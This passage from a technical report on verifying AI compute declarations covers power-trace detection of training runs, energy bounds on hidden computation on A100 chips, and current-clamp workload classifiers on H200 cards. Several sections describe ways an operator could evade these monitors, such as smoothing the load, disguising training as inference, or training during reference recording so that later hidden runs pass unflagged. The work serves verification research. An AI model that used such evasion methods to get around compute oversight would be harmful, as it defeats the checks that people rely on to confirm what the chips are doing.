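Every detection rate above comes from simulated power. Ko and Zhu matched their model to published measurements but couldn't test it against a facility, because operators keep their power readings private. The readings from Choukse and colleagues are good evidence that the swing exists in large production runs, but not that the tracker would detect it through a real site's cooling plant and power equipment. Kimpson and colleagues plan to repeat the work with an external meter on many GPUs, but don't yet have the hardware.

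The inference model is less well supported than the training model, and its errors could make training look either easier or harder to detect than it is. It treats a whole site as one inference service, but a real site runs many independent copies whose fluctuations would partly cancel. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) describes inference load as smooth, rising and falling with users' daily habits. A smoother load would make training easier to pick out. But some inference is regular. A company that processes a large batch of documents offline repeats similar calculations, and servers that only read incoming prompts may do the same. The simulated honest site includes no regular inference of this kind.

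The effect on false alarms could be large. In a separate test, the researchers tried classifiers that combine several features of the power trace on seven kinds of load. Five of the seven were not training, including an ordinary repetitive calculation, inference requests arriving in a regular rhythm, and a chip's power controller switching back and forth. The classifiers labeled each of the five as training at least 97 percent of the time. The controller is a problem in practice, since the power draw of an A100 that the researchers measured had a regular component between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz caused by the chip's own power management.

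A better detector would not fix this, because a test that uses only the power trace cannot distinguish two loads that produce the same trace. The researchers suggest keeping a list of known regular signals for each facility, as gravitational-wave observatories do for their instruments. Compiling it would require access to the site's hardware. Without such a list, an alarm justifies questioning the operator but does not prove what its chips were doing.

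The tracker can also miss training that has a different rhythm, or none. Some methods let GPUs update the model without waiting for each other, though Choukse and colleagues note that these can make training less accurate. Lockstep runs can also be missed if their iterations are long. The range Choukse and colleagues give for the largest jobs allows iterations of ten seconds, a cadence of 0.1 Hz, which is below the tracker's search range. A verifier could search lower frequencies with longer frames, but the published rates don't cover that case.

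The tracker is most useful where the declaration rules out training altogether. If a site is allowed to fine-tune models or run small training jobs, some lines will be legitimate. The verifier would then need to know how large the job behind each line is, which depends on how much computation the site's energy could have supported.

### Smoothing for the grid

Some operators already have good reasons to flatten the power swing. Long transmission lines and groups of generators have natural frequencies, many of them below 2.5 Hz, and a large load that pulses at one of them can cause oscillations or damage turbines. Utilities may therefore limit how far and how fast a data center's load can change. Recommendations on large loads from ESIG, a group that works on grid integration, include monitoring and rules for repeated cycling. Monitoring would give a verifier faster data, but the cycling rules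 would make a training run harder to detect in that data.

Choukse and colleagues describe three ways to smooth a training load:

- Software can give the GPUs extra calculations to do whenever their power would drop. Their version slowed training by less than 5 percent.
- NVIDIA's GB200 has a built-in setting that keeps each chip above a minimum power. In a simulation with the minimum at 90 percent of the chip's rating, the run used 10.5 percent more energy.
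- Batteries or capacitors in the racks can charge while the chips exchange results and discharge while they calculate, which wastes little energy.

Meta has used the software method on a training cluster that spans a region of several buildings. Ardestani and colleagues report that it removed the training pulses completely and slowed the run by less than 3 percent. They judged the removal from a chart of the cluster's power, which could look flat and still contain a small regular ripple, so the tracker might still find the run.

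When Kimpson and colleagues smoothed the load by suppressing half of the swing in a band around the cadence, the tracker's detection rate fell by at most 2 percentage points. Suppressing 90 percent or more near the middle of the search range cut the rate to between 45 and 63 percent. They did not model an energy store large enough to flatten the load completely, but they acknowledge that such a store would erase the signal at the facility meter.

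If an energy store smooths the facility's power draw, a second meter between the store and the accelerators would record the load before smoothing. A meter on the store itself would also work, because the store has to charge and discharge in time with the training run. If the store serves a whole site or a row of racks, either meter can stay well away from the chips. If each rack has its own store, the verifier would need many more meters, closer to the hardware.

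That answer doesn't cover Meta's method, in which the GPUs fill their own pauses, so the load is already smooth as it leaves the chip and there is no energy store to measure. An agreement could require operators to declare such software and switch it off during agreed test periods, but utilities may object when the power swings return. Meta's method also weakens the claim that hiding a run requires a large overhead. The 93 percent figure applies only to the strategies the researchers tested, while Meta smoothed a run for ordinary engineering reasons with an overhead of less than 3 percent.

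## How much hidden computation an energy reading leaves possible

Smoothing flattens the regular swings in a training run's power draw, but the chips still use the electricity. A verifier could therefore estimate how much work the chips did without identifying the kind of work. The operator declares how many operations its chips performed, the verifier reads the energy they used, and any energy that the declared work can't explain points to undeclared work.

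*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much computation could escape an energy check. In its worst case for one NVIDIA A100, the hidden work equals 1.16 times what the chip could have done in the same period at full speed in its declared number format.

### The energy cost of an operation

A chip's power draw has a part that grows with its work and a part that doesn't:

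$$P = rF + P_0$$

$P$ is the power, $F$ is the number of operations (multiplications or additions) per second, and $r$ is the energy each additional operation uses. $P_0$ is the overhead power the chip draws even when it calculates nothing. If $r$ were constant, a verifier could subtract the overhead from a meter reading and divide by $r$ to get the number of operations.

But $r$ varies a great deal. Transistors use energy when they switch, so the cost of an operation depends on how many of them switch and at what voltage. Kimpson and colleagues separate four influences:

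- **Number format.** Chips can calculate with 32-bit, 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and shorter numbers engage less circuitry. Between the most and least expensive formats, the cost differed by a factor of 13.5.
- **Data values.** A circuit that receives the same bits over and over barely switches. Multiplying zeros cost a little over half as much as multiplying numbers chosen to flip every bit, a factor of 1.88.
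- **Distance.** Fetching numbers from the chip's main memory costs more than reusing numbers already close by. The factor was only 1.04 here, because the test program did far more calculating than fetching.
- **Voltage.** The chip's driver raises and lowers the voltage along with the clock speed. The researchers couldn't control the clock on their machines, so they estimated a factor of about 1.5 from published physics.

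In one experiment, the same matrix multiplication ran in 60 combinations of format, data and distance, and the chip's own counter measured the energy. The most efficient combination used 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, and the least efficient used 19.5. One kilowatt-hour on an energy meter could therefore represent anything from $1.8 \times 10^{17}$ to $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ operations.

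Other groups have found that a GPU's power draw depends on the numbers it processes. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, measured power differences of up to 67 percent on an A100 that ran the same multiplication on different numbers. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports that the version that drew more power also ran about 4 percent slower, so each operation used about 1.7 times as much energy. It also cites Gregersen and colleagues, who found power changes approaching 40 percent on the A100 and repeated some of their tests on the H100 and two other GPUs.

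The factor of 13.5 for number formats is probably an extreme, because the test program only multiplied matrices. *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026) attributes most of a processor's energy use to moving data and only a tiny fraction to the arithmetic units. In *Characterizing GPU Energy Usage in Exascale-Ready Portable Science Applications* (2025), switching to shorter numbers saved 6 to 25 percent of the energy in one scientific program and 45 percent in another. Energy per operation also depends on clock speed. *Pagoda* (2025), a study of small AI chips for use outside data centers, found that it was lowest at 0.7 gigahertz, about half the chip's top speed.

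### Deriving the bound

Suppose the operator has declared its work and the verifier has confirmed that it ran in 16-bit numbers. A power meter can't confirm the number format, so Kimpson and colleagues assume that some separate protocol does. The verifier still doesn't know the data values, which also affect energy use, so it knows the energy of a declared operation only to within a range.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the A100 |
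|---|---|---|
| $h$ | Declared work, as a share of the most the chip could do in the declared format | 0 to 1, chosen by the operator |
| $r_{lo}$, $r_{hi}$ | Lowest and highest energy per declared operation | 1.10 and 2.19 pJ |
| $r_{cov}$ | Lowest extra energy per hidden operation | 0.51 pJ |
| $\Delta P_0$ | Difference between the highest and lowest overhead | 41.2 W |
| $F_{max}$ | Peak speed in the declared format | 312 trillion operations per second |
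| $\gamma$ | Peak speed in the hidden format divided by $F_{max}$ | 2 |

An honest operator's data may have needed a lot of energy per operation, and its overhead may have been high, so the verifier has to accept any reading up to the most energy the declared work could have needed. For $C_{dec}$ declared operations over a period $T$, that limit is $r_{hi}C_{dec} + P_{hi}T$, where $r_{hi}$ is the highest energy per operation and $P_{hi}$ is the highest overhead power.

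Now suppose the data were in fact cheap and the overhead low. The declared work then used only $r_{lo}C_{dec} + P_{lo}T$, and the gap between the two amounts could have paid for other work. Dividing the gap by the lowest cost of a hidden operation gives the most hidden operations, $C_{cov}$, that the reading can't rule out:

$$C_{cov} \le \frac{(r_{hi} - r_{lo})\,C_{dec} + \Delta P_0\,T}{r_{cov}}$$

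Both sides are easier to interpret as shares of $F_{max}T$, the most operations the chip could do in that time in the declared format. The length of the period then cancels, which leaves the energy limit:

$$\frac{C_{cov}}{F_{max}T} \le s\,h + b, \qquad s = \frac{r_{hi} - r_{lo}}{r_{cov}}, \qquad b = \frac{\Delta P_0}{r_{cov}\,F_{max}}$$

For the A100, $s$ is about 2.14 and $b$ is about 0.26. The energy limit rises with $h$ because more declared work means more uncertainty about how much energy that work used.

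Hidden work also needs time on the chip. Declared work that takes up a share $h$ of the chip's capacity leaves a share $1-h$. An A100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so it could fit $2(1-h)$ of them into the remainder. This spare-capacity limit falls as $h$ rises. The bound, $\beta$, is the smaller of the two:

$$\beta(h) = \min\left[\,s\,h + b,\;(1-h)\,\gamma\,\right]$$

The operator decides how much work to declare, so a cautious verifier has to use the largest value of $\beta$. This maximum occurs where the two limits are equal, at $h = (\gamma - b)/(s + \gamma)$, which is 0.42 for the A100.

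The 1.16 can be worked out from one second of operation at that point. The declared work is 42 percent of 312 trillion, or 131 trillion operations, and it used between 144 and 287 joules. That range leaves an uncertainty of 143 joules, and the overhead adds 41, for a total of 184. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, 184 joules is enough for about 361 trillion hidden operations, which is 1.16 times 312 trillion. The other 58 percent of the second is just long enough for the chip to perform them in 8-bit format.

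The share can exceed 1 because the calculation counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. If the hidden work must also be 16-bit, the worst case falls to 0.66. That restriction is reasonable if the concern is a secret frontier training run, since Kimpson and colleagues don't consider 8-bit integer training a viable way to produce a frontier model. The 1.16 figure also relies on NVIDIA's published peak speeds. In the researchers' own tests, 8-bit work ran only 1.25 times as fast as 16-bit work, which would lower that figure to 0.91.

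The bound is much tighter at either end of the range. A chip that the operator declares idle could be doing hidden work equal to 0.26 of its capacity, and one that it declares 90 percent busy could be doing at most 0.2. At full declared capacity, the bound is zero.

Real training runs fall in the looser part of the range. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports training a language model on A100s at an average of about 21 percent of the chips' peak speed, with a best stretch of 31 percent. At 21 percent, $\beta$ is about 0.71. Much of the apparently spare capacity in such a run isn't available, because the chips are waiting for data or for each other. A verifier that knew the best speed a given workload could reach could set a tighter limit, but Baker and colleagues list estimating that speed as an unsolved research problem.

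### How the researchers measured the inputs

The overhead band comes from 25 readings of an A100 with no declared work running. A cold card drew 62.9 watts, and one that had just finished heavy work drew 96.2 watts before settling toward 76. The researchers widened this range by 5 percent at each end to allow for error in the chip's counter, which gave 59.8 to 101.0 watts.

The researchers measured the energy that hidden operations add by inserting extra work into an otherwise fixed ten-second period. In every period, the card did the same 16-bit work for the first three seconds, then a varying amount of extra 8-bit work, then nothing. Each extra operation added 0.53 picojoules, and the researchers used the lower end of the confidence interval, 0.51. Dividing the total energy used during the extra work by the number of extra operations would have given a figure 0.26 picojoules higher, because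 that total includes energy the card would have used anyway, which hidden work doesn't add to the reading.

### The demonstrated minimum

The figure of 1.16 is an upper limit, and a real chip may never reach it. It assumes that declared work, hidden work and overhead all use the least energy they can in the same period, and nobody has found a workload that achieves this.

Kimpson and colleagues tested how much undeclared work could go undetected in practice by comparing pairs of runs on a second A100. Both runs completed the same declared work in ten seconds, and one also did undeclared work. They counted the extra work as undetected if the run's energy stayed within three standard deviations of the honest runs' average. The largest undetected amount was 41 percent of the chip's capacity, when declared work used 21.6 percent. The formula gives 72 percent for the same level of declared work.

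The true worst case for this chip, given a meter and a confirmed number format, therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16. The lower figure is better established because a test on real hardware reached it, although the repeat that used the most energy passed by less than 1 percent of the honest average. Even 0.41 is a large gap for an agreement that limits computation. If it held across a whole fleet, an operator with 10,000 A100s could hide the equivalent of about 4,100 of them running at full speed.

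### Re-running the declared work

The most direct way to reduce the uncertainty is to measure how much energy the declared work uses. In a scheme Scher and Thiergart describe, the operator records what its chips did and hands over enough information to repeat part of the work. A data center that both sides trust then reruns that part and, ideally, reports only whether the result matches the declaration.

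If a verifier re-ran the declared work, a matching result would be evidence that the operator really did it, and the verifier could use the energy measured in the repeat instead of the range of 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. Some uncertainty would remain because two chips never draw exactly the same power. On three more A100s, the researchers' energy measurements agreed to within 2 to 3 percent. They assume a difference of 0.05 picojoules between the verifier's chips and the operator's, which lowers $\beta$ from 1.16 to 0.34. A difference of 0.2 picojoules, which they consider possible between chips from different makers, would give a $\beta$ of about 0.54.

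This improvement depends on knowing the operator's clock speed. The verifier repeats the work at its own clock speed, and if the operator's chips ran at a different speed and voltage, the energy per operation could differ by a factor of up to 1.5 in either direction. The researchers find that without this information, $\beta$ stays near 1, so re-running the work gains the verifier very little. They see three ways to learn the clock speed, none of which is deployable today: the chip could sign its own clock readings, the site could fix its clocks by policy, or an antenna near the rack could pick up the signal the chip's circuits radiate.

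The trusted data center doesn't exist yet either. Scher and Thiergart think it might need new hardware or very strict security, because the models and data it handled could be as sensitive as the locations of nuclear weapons. Baker and colleagues also want tests that can detect code and data an operator designed to pass a partial re-run. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), replaying a run from saved checkpoints takes little compute but gives only statistical assurance. Cryptographic proof would be stronger, but the computation it requires is still a serious obstacle.

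*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes another proposed check, which does not use the chips' energy consumption. The verifier records a timestamped fingerprint of all data entering and leaving the data center, and the operator must later show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. This would make it harder to declare one job and run another, and a verifier could use it alongside an energy reading.

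### From 0.34 to 0.059

Kimpson and colleagues lower the bound further by making two assumptions about the hidden work and the chip, but a verifier could not confirm either one with a meter.

The figure of 0.51 picojoules comes from multiplying zeros, which does no useful work. For a more realistic figure, the researchers ran one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an openly available language model, in 8-bit numbers on data from real text. Each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules in one version of the test and at least 3.16 in the other. If all hidden work uses at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, the same unexplained energy is enough for about a fifth as many operations, and $\beta$ falls to 0.071. The researchers don't claim that every useful computation needs this much energy, so the estimate covers only work that resembles what they tested.

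The last assumption is about overhead. The lowest overhead reading came from a cold card with no program loaded, and a chip that has been working can't be in that state. Leaving out the cold readings narrows the overhead band from 41.2 to 31.3 watts and lowers $\beta$ to 0.059.

| What the verifier knows or assumes, each added to the ones above | Largest hidden share | Available today? |
|---|---|---|
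| Number format of the declared work | 1.16 | Only with a separate check of the format |
| Clock speed and location of the data | Not calculated | No |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 0.34 | No, because it needs the clock speed and a trusted data center |
| Hidden work costs at least 2.53 pJ per operation | 0.071 | An assumption, not a measurement |
| The chip was warm throughout | 0.059 | An assumption, though a safe one for a busy chip |

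Because the rows build on one another, the last three figures depend on a clock reading that no verifier can get yet. About 70 percent of the final 0.059 comes from the overhead. If a trusted on-site channel reported the overhead directly, the remainder would be about 0.03.

### Converting megawatt-hours into declared FLOP

A declaration feed could divide a site's energy use by an assumed energy per operation and report the result in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act already uses that unit for its $10^{25}$ threshold.

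Energy per operation varies widely across published training runs. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open Swiss language model, estimates $6.74 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and 5 gigawatt-hours for the largest version, or 2.7 picojoules per operation. The 5 gigawatt-hours cover 90 days on 4,096 chips, including overheads. The 6 million GPU-hours recorded for the main run would come to 3.4 gigawatt-hours, or 1.8 picojoules per operation. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (2026) covers four Arabic language models trained on A100s, and its figures work out to 6.5 to 7.1 picojoules per operation.

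A site that used 10 gigawatt-hours would have performed about $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ operations at Apertus's higher rate, which is above the EU threshold, and $5 \times 10^{24}$ at Noor's, which is below it. Some of the difference arises because the Apertus chips are newer and because Noor's energy figure includes other equipment. It must, since it comes to nearly 700 watts per A100, far above the chip's 400-watt rating. A feed would have to account for the chips' age and the equipment included in the reading at every site.

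These figures also can't calibrate a feed, because they aren't independent measurements of energy. The Apertus developers multiplied GPU-hours by an assumed 560 watts per module, and did the same for *Apertus 1.5* (2026). A further problem is that the training runs logged in the second report took about 2 million GPU-hours, while the whole project received 9 million. A site meter would also record the energy used by the rest of the project, such as experiments, evaluations and failed attempts.

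Much of that other work doesn't have to be included in an EU declaration. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers leave out evaluations and failed experiments, as long as the results don't contribute to the model. Developers may choose how to estimate their compute, but the estimate should be accurate to within 30 percent.

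Even for a single chip with a known number format, an energy reading would probably not meet that standard. At 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation, the same amount of energy could correspond to operation counts that differ by a factor of two, so the best single estimate could be off by 33 percent. That figure leaves out overhead and assumes no hidden work. The European Commission also asks developers to count all operations equally, whatever their number format, although an 8-bit operation can use a small fraction of the energy of a 32-bit one.

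One of the Commission's methods for estimating compute multiplies the number of chips by the duration of use, the chips' peak speed and their average utilization. A meter could help check the duration, because an idle chip draws much less power than a busy one, but utilization is harder to check. In a worked example, the Commission assumes 50 percent utilization for a model trained on H100s and arrives at $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. At the 21 percent that EngGPT2's developers measured, the same chip-hours would give about $2.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

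A feed could more safely report an upper limit on the work. The maximum number of operations per second an A100 can perform at a given power is that power minus the lowest overhead, divided by 0.51 picojoules per operation. At 200 watts, the limit is about 275 trillion operations per second, less than half the chip's peak 8-bit speed of 624 trillion. At the full 400 watts, it is about 667 trillion, which is more than the chip can do. A low reading therefore limits the work, but a high reading adds nothing to what a verifier already knows from the chip's model and the hours it ran. If each useful operation takes at least 2.53 picojoules, the limit at 400 watts falls to about 134 trillion, but that limit rests on the same unverified assumption as the 0.071 above.

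### One chip model and its own energy counter

All these measurements come from A100s in one cluster, and the A100 is two generations behind NVIDIA's newest data-center chips. The formula applies to any chip, but $s$, $b$ and $\gamma$ would differ. Recent GPUs have fast arithmetic in 4-bit formats, which could raise $\gamma$. If 4-bit operations ran four times as fast as 16-bit ones and the energy figures stayed the same, the worst case would rise from 1.16 to about 1.56. The energy figures would change too, so this estimate indicates only the direction.

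The biggest gap in the A100 results themselves is probably that the tests of declared work barely varied the clock speed. The driver kept it within 3 percent of constant, while a real operator could choose a much lower speed. The range of 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules may therefore be too narrow, and 1.16 too low. On the other hand, the formula may allow too much hidden computation because it uses only total energy. A chip's power can change only so fast, so a verifier who also used the second-by-second record might be able to rule out some combinations that the formula allows.

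There is no bound yet on hidden computation for a whole facility. An operator with thousands of chips decides how to divide the declared work among them, and each chip has its own spare capacity, so the single-chip result doesn't simply scale up. The figure of 4,100 hidden A100s above is therefore only a rough illustration.

A facility meter would also add uncertainty. At the earlier example site with 1,024 H100s, if the PUE is between 1.2 and 1.4, the computing equipment's share of the 1.7 megawatts is uncertain by about 200 kilowatts, or nearly 200 watts per chip. That is almost five times the overhead band of one A100. Submetering the computing equipment would remove only this part of the error.

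Kimpson and colleagues also read energy from the chip's own counter, which the operator would control in a real inspection. NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for that counter on the A100, so the 5 percent margin comes from its figure for older chips. The researchers describe replacing the counter with a verifier's own meter on the power supply as a natural next step, but that meter would have a calibration error and would include power-conversion losses, both of which would widen the overhead band.

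## Current probes clamped to a GPU's power cable

A verifier that doesn't want to rely on a chip's own energy counter can measure the electricity going into the chip. Some GPUs are cards with their own power cable, and a sensor can clip around that cable without cutting it. In two experiments from the autumn of 2026, researchers did this with an H200, the H100's successor. They wanted to know whether rapid changes in the current reveal what kind of work the chip is doing, and weren't trying to measure energy.

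### How the clamp works

Both experiments used a Rogowski coil, a long, thin coil of wire bent into a loop around the cable. When the current in the cable changes, its magnetic field changes too, and this produces a voltage in the coil:

$$v(t) = M\,\frac{dI}{dt}$$

$I$ is the current and $M$ is a constant that depends on the coil. An electronic circuit adds up this voltage over time to recover the shape of the current, and a digitizer turns the result into numbers. Micsig's *Rogowski AC Current Probe* (2024), the manufacturer's guide to one such series, describes a coil 1.6 millimeters thick that doesn't damage the conductor. Under the guide's instructions, users switch off the circuit before fitting the coil, so a verifier would have to interrupt each server's work once.

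A steady current produces no voltage in the coil. The probes in both experiments detected changes between 34 Hz and 30 MHz, so they couldn't provide the energy measurement that the bound on hidden computation requires. To get that measurement, a verifier would need a sensor that also measures steady current, plus a voltage reading. The probes also can't directly record a training cycle that repeats once a second. But the strength of the fast ripple in the current varies with the chip's work, so software can track slower changes by calculating the ripple's strength every few milliseconds.

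The signal travels from the coil to a digitizer and a computer that the verifier owns, so the operator's software never handles it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, instead classify workloads from the chip's own counters, and must assume that the operator can't alter those readings. The clamp's readings can be trusted only if nobody tampers with the probe, its cable or the digitizer, and in a building that the operator controls, the verifier would probably need seals or cameras to be sure of that.

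Separate equipment is also easier to replace. Baker and colleagues point out that with security features built into an AI chip, the same hardware runs the work and checks it, and that correcting a design flaw could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. But an outside sensor measures only a side effect of the computation, which leaves room for error and evasion.

### Learning what training looks like

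Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the current drawn by one H200 about 10 million times a second (10 MHz). They ran inference and three kinds of fine-tuning on each of 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, as well as 25 non-AI workloads, including sorting, copying memory and leaving the chip idle. They made ten five-second recordings of each model-task combination and each non-AI workload, for a total of 930 traces.

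The researchers reduced every trace to 30 numbers. Most describe how the signal's power is spread over frequencies, and the rest describe its rhythm, such as how regularly it repeats and how much of the time it is quiet. None depends on the absolute size of the current. A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer, first separated AI work from other work and then training from inference.

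The forest correctly classified 97 percent of the traces from models it had not seen before, compared with 55 percent for always guessing "training."

The clearest sign of training is the optimizer update, the last of the three parts of a training step. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions from a batch of data. In the backward pass, the chip calculates how each weight should change, and in the optimizer update it changes them. Inference needs only the forward pass. The forward and backward passes produce a fairly flat signal, while the update's signal is quieter and has more of its power at low frequencies. This is probably because the update does little arithmetic on each weight, so the chip spends much of the time moving weights in and out of memory.

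This dip differs from the one in a whole site's power, because a lone GPU has no others to exchange results with. The optimizer update is hard for an operator to avoid, because a model learns by changing its weights.

A verifier could use a recorder much slower than 10 MHz. Nearly all of the signal's power lies below 20,000 Hz, and the phases of training differ most below 200 Hz. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the rate to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy fell only from 96.6 to 94.6 percent. At two bytes a reading, the lower rate would reduce the raw data from about 1.7 terabytes per GPU per day to under 7 gigabytes.

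The 97 percent figure applies to fairly simple recordings. Each trace contains a single workload that repeats for the whole five seconds, whereas a working GPU switches between jobs and waits for requests. The inference traces also cover only prompt processing, although a real service spends much of its time generating text.

### Results against disguised training

Gargiulo and Kulp then acted as an operator trying to disguise training as inference. They tried four strategies, which produced another 680 traces, and measured how much each one slowed training on four of the models. The forest was trained on examples of other disguises but none of the strategy under test.

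| | Three of the strategies | Hardest strategy to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Training detected by the forest | at least 99% | 48–88% |
| Training detected with an additional test | – | at least 98% |
| Training speed lost | 28–56% | 34–69% |

The additional test looks for a single optimizer update anywhere in the recording. The forest's 30 numbers summarize the whole five seconds, so a brief update hardly affects them. The test instead finds the quietest 20 milliseconds and compares them with the rest:

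$$\text{dip depth} = 1 - \frac{\text{lowest 20-millisecond average of the ripple}}{\text{median ripple}}$$

If the dip is deep enough and most of its power lies below 10,000 Hz, the test labels the recording as training. The frequency condition excludes idle periods, because the idle signal is mostly high-frequency noise.

This test raises the false-alarm rate by 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points on recordings that the researchers had not used to set the threshold. A day contains 17,280 five-second windows, so at those rates continuous use would add roughly 100 to 430 false alarms per GPU per day. A verifier would have to wait for several alarms in a row before acting.

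A 28 percent loss of speed means that the operator needs about 1.4 times as much chip time for the same training, and a 69 percent loss means 3.3 times as much. The more efficient way of evading the site-level tracker is equivalent to a loss of about 48 percent. Scher and Thiergart assume that a state could easily absorb a 20 percent increase in cost, so these penalties are larger than the ones they feared. But Gargiulo and Kulp don't claim to have tested every kind of evasion, and an operator might find one that slows training less.

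### Learning what the declared work looks like

Any classifier of this kind depends on the examples of training that its designers thought to include. Scher and Thiergart's idea, a signature check, avoids this by recording known workloads while an inspector has temporary access to the code. After the inspector leaves, software compares later measurements with the recording, and the inspector reviews the code again if they differ.

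Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the idea with a clamp on the power cable of one H200 NVL, the card version of the chip. The 23.4 hours of recordings contain declared work (reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle), non-AI work, openly run training, and training under five evasion strategies. Every AI job used the same small language model, with 168 million parameters.

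The software cuts the recording into five-second windows and describes each with 25 numbers adapted from Gargiulo and Kulp's. The detector is an isolation forest trained only on declared work. Each of its 500 trees repeatedly picks one of the 25 numbers at random and splits the windows at a random value of it. Unusual windows take fewer splits to separate from the rest, so the number of splits gives a score for how much a window differs from the declared work.

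The check then needs a threshold score above which a window counts as a departure from declared work. Kimpson set it so that 95 percent of the windows in a separate recording of declared work scored below it. The reference recording therefore has two parts, a learning set for training the detector on declared work and a threshold set for choosing that score.

The check flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained prohibited training, including all five kinds of hidden training, although it had learned from none of them. These detection rates come from recordings that Kimpson also used to develop the method. On a separate test day, the false-positive rates were 0.6 percent for text generation and 0.1 percent for idle time.

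The software scores a new window every second and raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold. The test day included 188 complete episodes of training during declared inference, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. An alarm was already active when 47 of the episodes began, and Kimpson counted these as detections because the monitor seldom flagged the gaps between episodes. The test day did not include the kind of hidden training that most resembles declared work.

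The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the alarm came. Text generation lasted only about 28 minutes and set off no alarm, which is still compatible with a rate as high as 6.3 alarms an hour. The test day included no prompt reading. The false-alarm rate of a busy GPU is therefore nearly unknown, which matters at a site with thousands of GPUs.

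Kimpson also examined how long a reference stays valid. Text generation looked much the same on all the days of recording. With a reference that covered several sessions, the check flagged only 5 of 850 windows, each the first window of a run. But it flagged 29 percent of the text generation on other days when the reference came from about four minutes of a single run. Inspectors would therefore have to record the reference over several days.

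The margin between permitted and hidden work is small. The threshold was 0.629, and the least conspicuous hidden run never scored below 0.658. When Kimpson resampled the few runs that set the threshold, it ranged from 0.545 to 0.641. The hidden run's lowest score was still above the highest of these thresholds, but only by 0.017.

### When the reference recording is wrong

The operator's own chips produce the reference, so it can be wrong by accident or because the operator interfered. Kimpson changed the reference in several ways and found that the check can fail visibly or silently. When it fails visibly, it sets off alarms on honest work, so the verifier can tell that something is wrong. When it fails silently, it misses hidden training without raising extra alarms.

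If inspectors record a GPU generating text but forget to record it idling, the monitor treats idle time as a departure from the recorded work. In Kimpson's test, such a monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of idle time. This makes it useless, but the verifier would notice within minutes and could add the missing idle recording.

The failure becomes silent if idle time is missing from the learning set but present in the threshold set. The detector still gives idle time high anomaly scores, and these scores raise the threshold from 0.629 to 0.786 because 95 percent of the threshold set must fall below it. Hidden training then scores below the threshold too. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work.

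An operator could also train a model while the inspectors are recording. Adding 90 seconds of training (18 windows) to a 28-minute threshold set was enough to conceal the least conspicuous hidden run. Training in the learning set also weakens detection, because the detector then treats it as normal. About four minutes of training in an hour of recording completely hid one ordinary fine-tuning run.

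A verifier can test for silent failures by having the GPU run a known training workload and checking that the monitor flags it, which is called a positive control.

| State of the reference | Hidden training | Declared work | Openly run training (the control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 episodes detected | No alarm on text generation, one on idle time | 100% flagged |
| Idle time only in the threshold set | All 188 episodes missed | No alarm | 0.17% flagged |
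| Training makes up 5% of the threshold set | Least conspicuous run missed | Fewer flags than before | Over 99% flagged |
| Training makes up 7% of the learning set | Not reported at this share | No extra flags | 0% or 100% flagged, depending on the type of training |

The control immediately reveals the fault in the monitor with the misplaced idle recording. It does not reveal the fault in the monitor whose threshold set contains a little training, because openly run training still scores above the raised threshold, while the hidden run no longer does. The last row has a similar problem. The monitor missed full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights, but still flagged a lighter method that trains only a small set of added weights. A verifier who used the lighter method as the control would wrongly conclude that the monitor was working.

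A useful control therefore has to resemble the declared work about as closely as the hidden training would. The check can learn without examples of disguised training, but a verifier still needs some to test it, which makes the method less appealing.

The best protection is to control how the reference is made, with inspectors present who can confirm what is running. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may find it hard to confirm that the code they see is the code that runs. Kimpson compares the problem to warhead verification, in which inspectors check warheads against a template and must also establish that the template is genuine.

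### Which approach suits an automatic declaration

Only the classifier's output could go straight into a declaration. It labels each window as training, inference or other work, which is the information required in the line on use. The signature check only tests whether the work matches what the operator declared, so somebody still has to write the declaration.

An alarm from the signature check also doesn't prove that training took place. In Kimpson's test, undeclared non-AI work kept the monitor in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. A harmless software change would also trigger an alarm if it altered the current enough. Kimpson suggests treating an alarm like an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry and may have an innocent explanation.

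Kimpson's classifier and the signature check perform about equally well when each learns on the GPU it monitors. The classifier detected every window of the least conspicuous hidden run and wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of text generation, compared with 0.6 percent for the signature check. But a verifier who can collect labeled training examples on the operator's own chip has already solved much of the problem. More often, the verifier would bring a classifier built elsewhere.

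Kimpson trained classifiers on Gargiulo and Kulp's published traces and applied them to the new recordings. The classifier trained on examples of disguised training caught all of the similar hidden runs in Kimpson's data, but it also labeled every window of prompt reading as training. The classifier trained without those examples mislabeled only 2.4 percent of prompt reading but missed the least conspicuous hidden run entirely. The equipment may explain some of these errors, because Kimpson sampled more slowly and without a filter that the original recordings had. Kimpson's version of the method also reached only 91 percent accuracy on Gargiulo and Kulp's traces.

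This error would be serious in an automatic feed, because a site that only answered users' requests could appear in its own declaration as a training site whenever it processed long prompts. The signature check avoids the error if the reference includes prompt reading. If it doesn't, the verifier can usually tell from the alarms what is missing.

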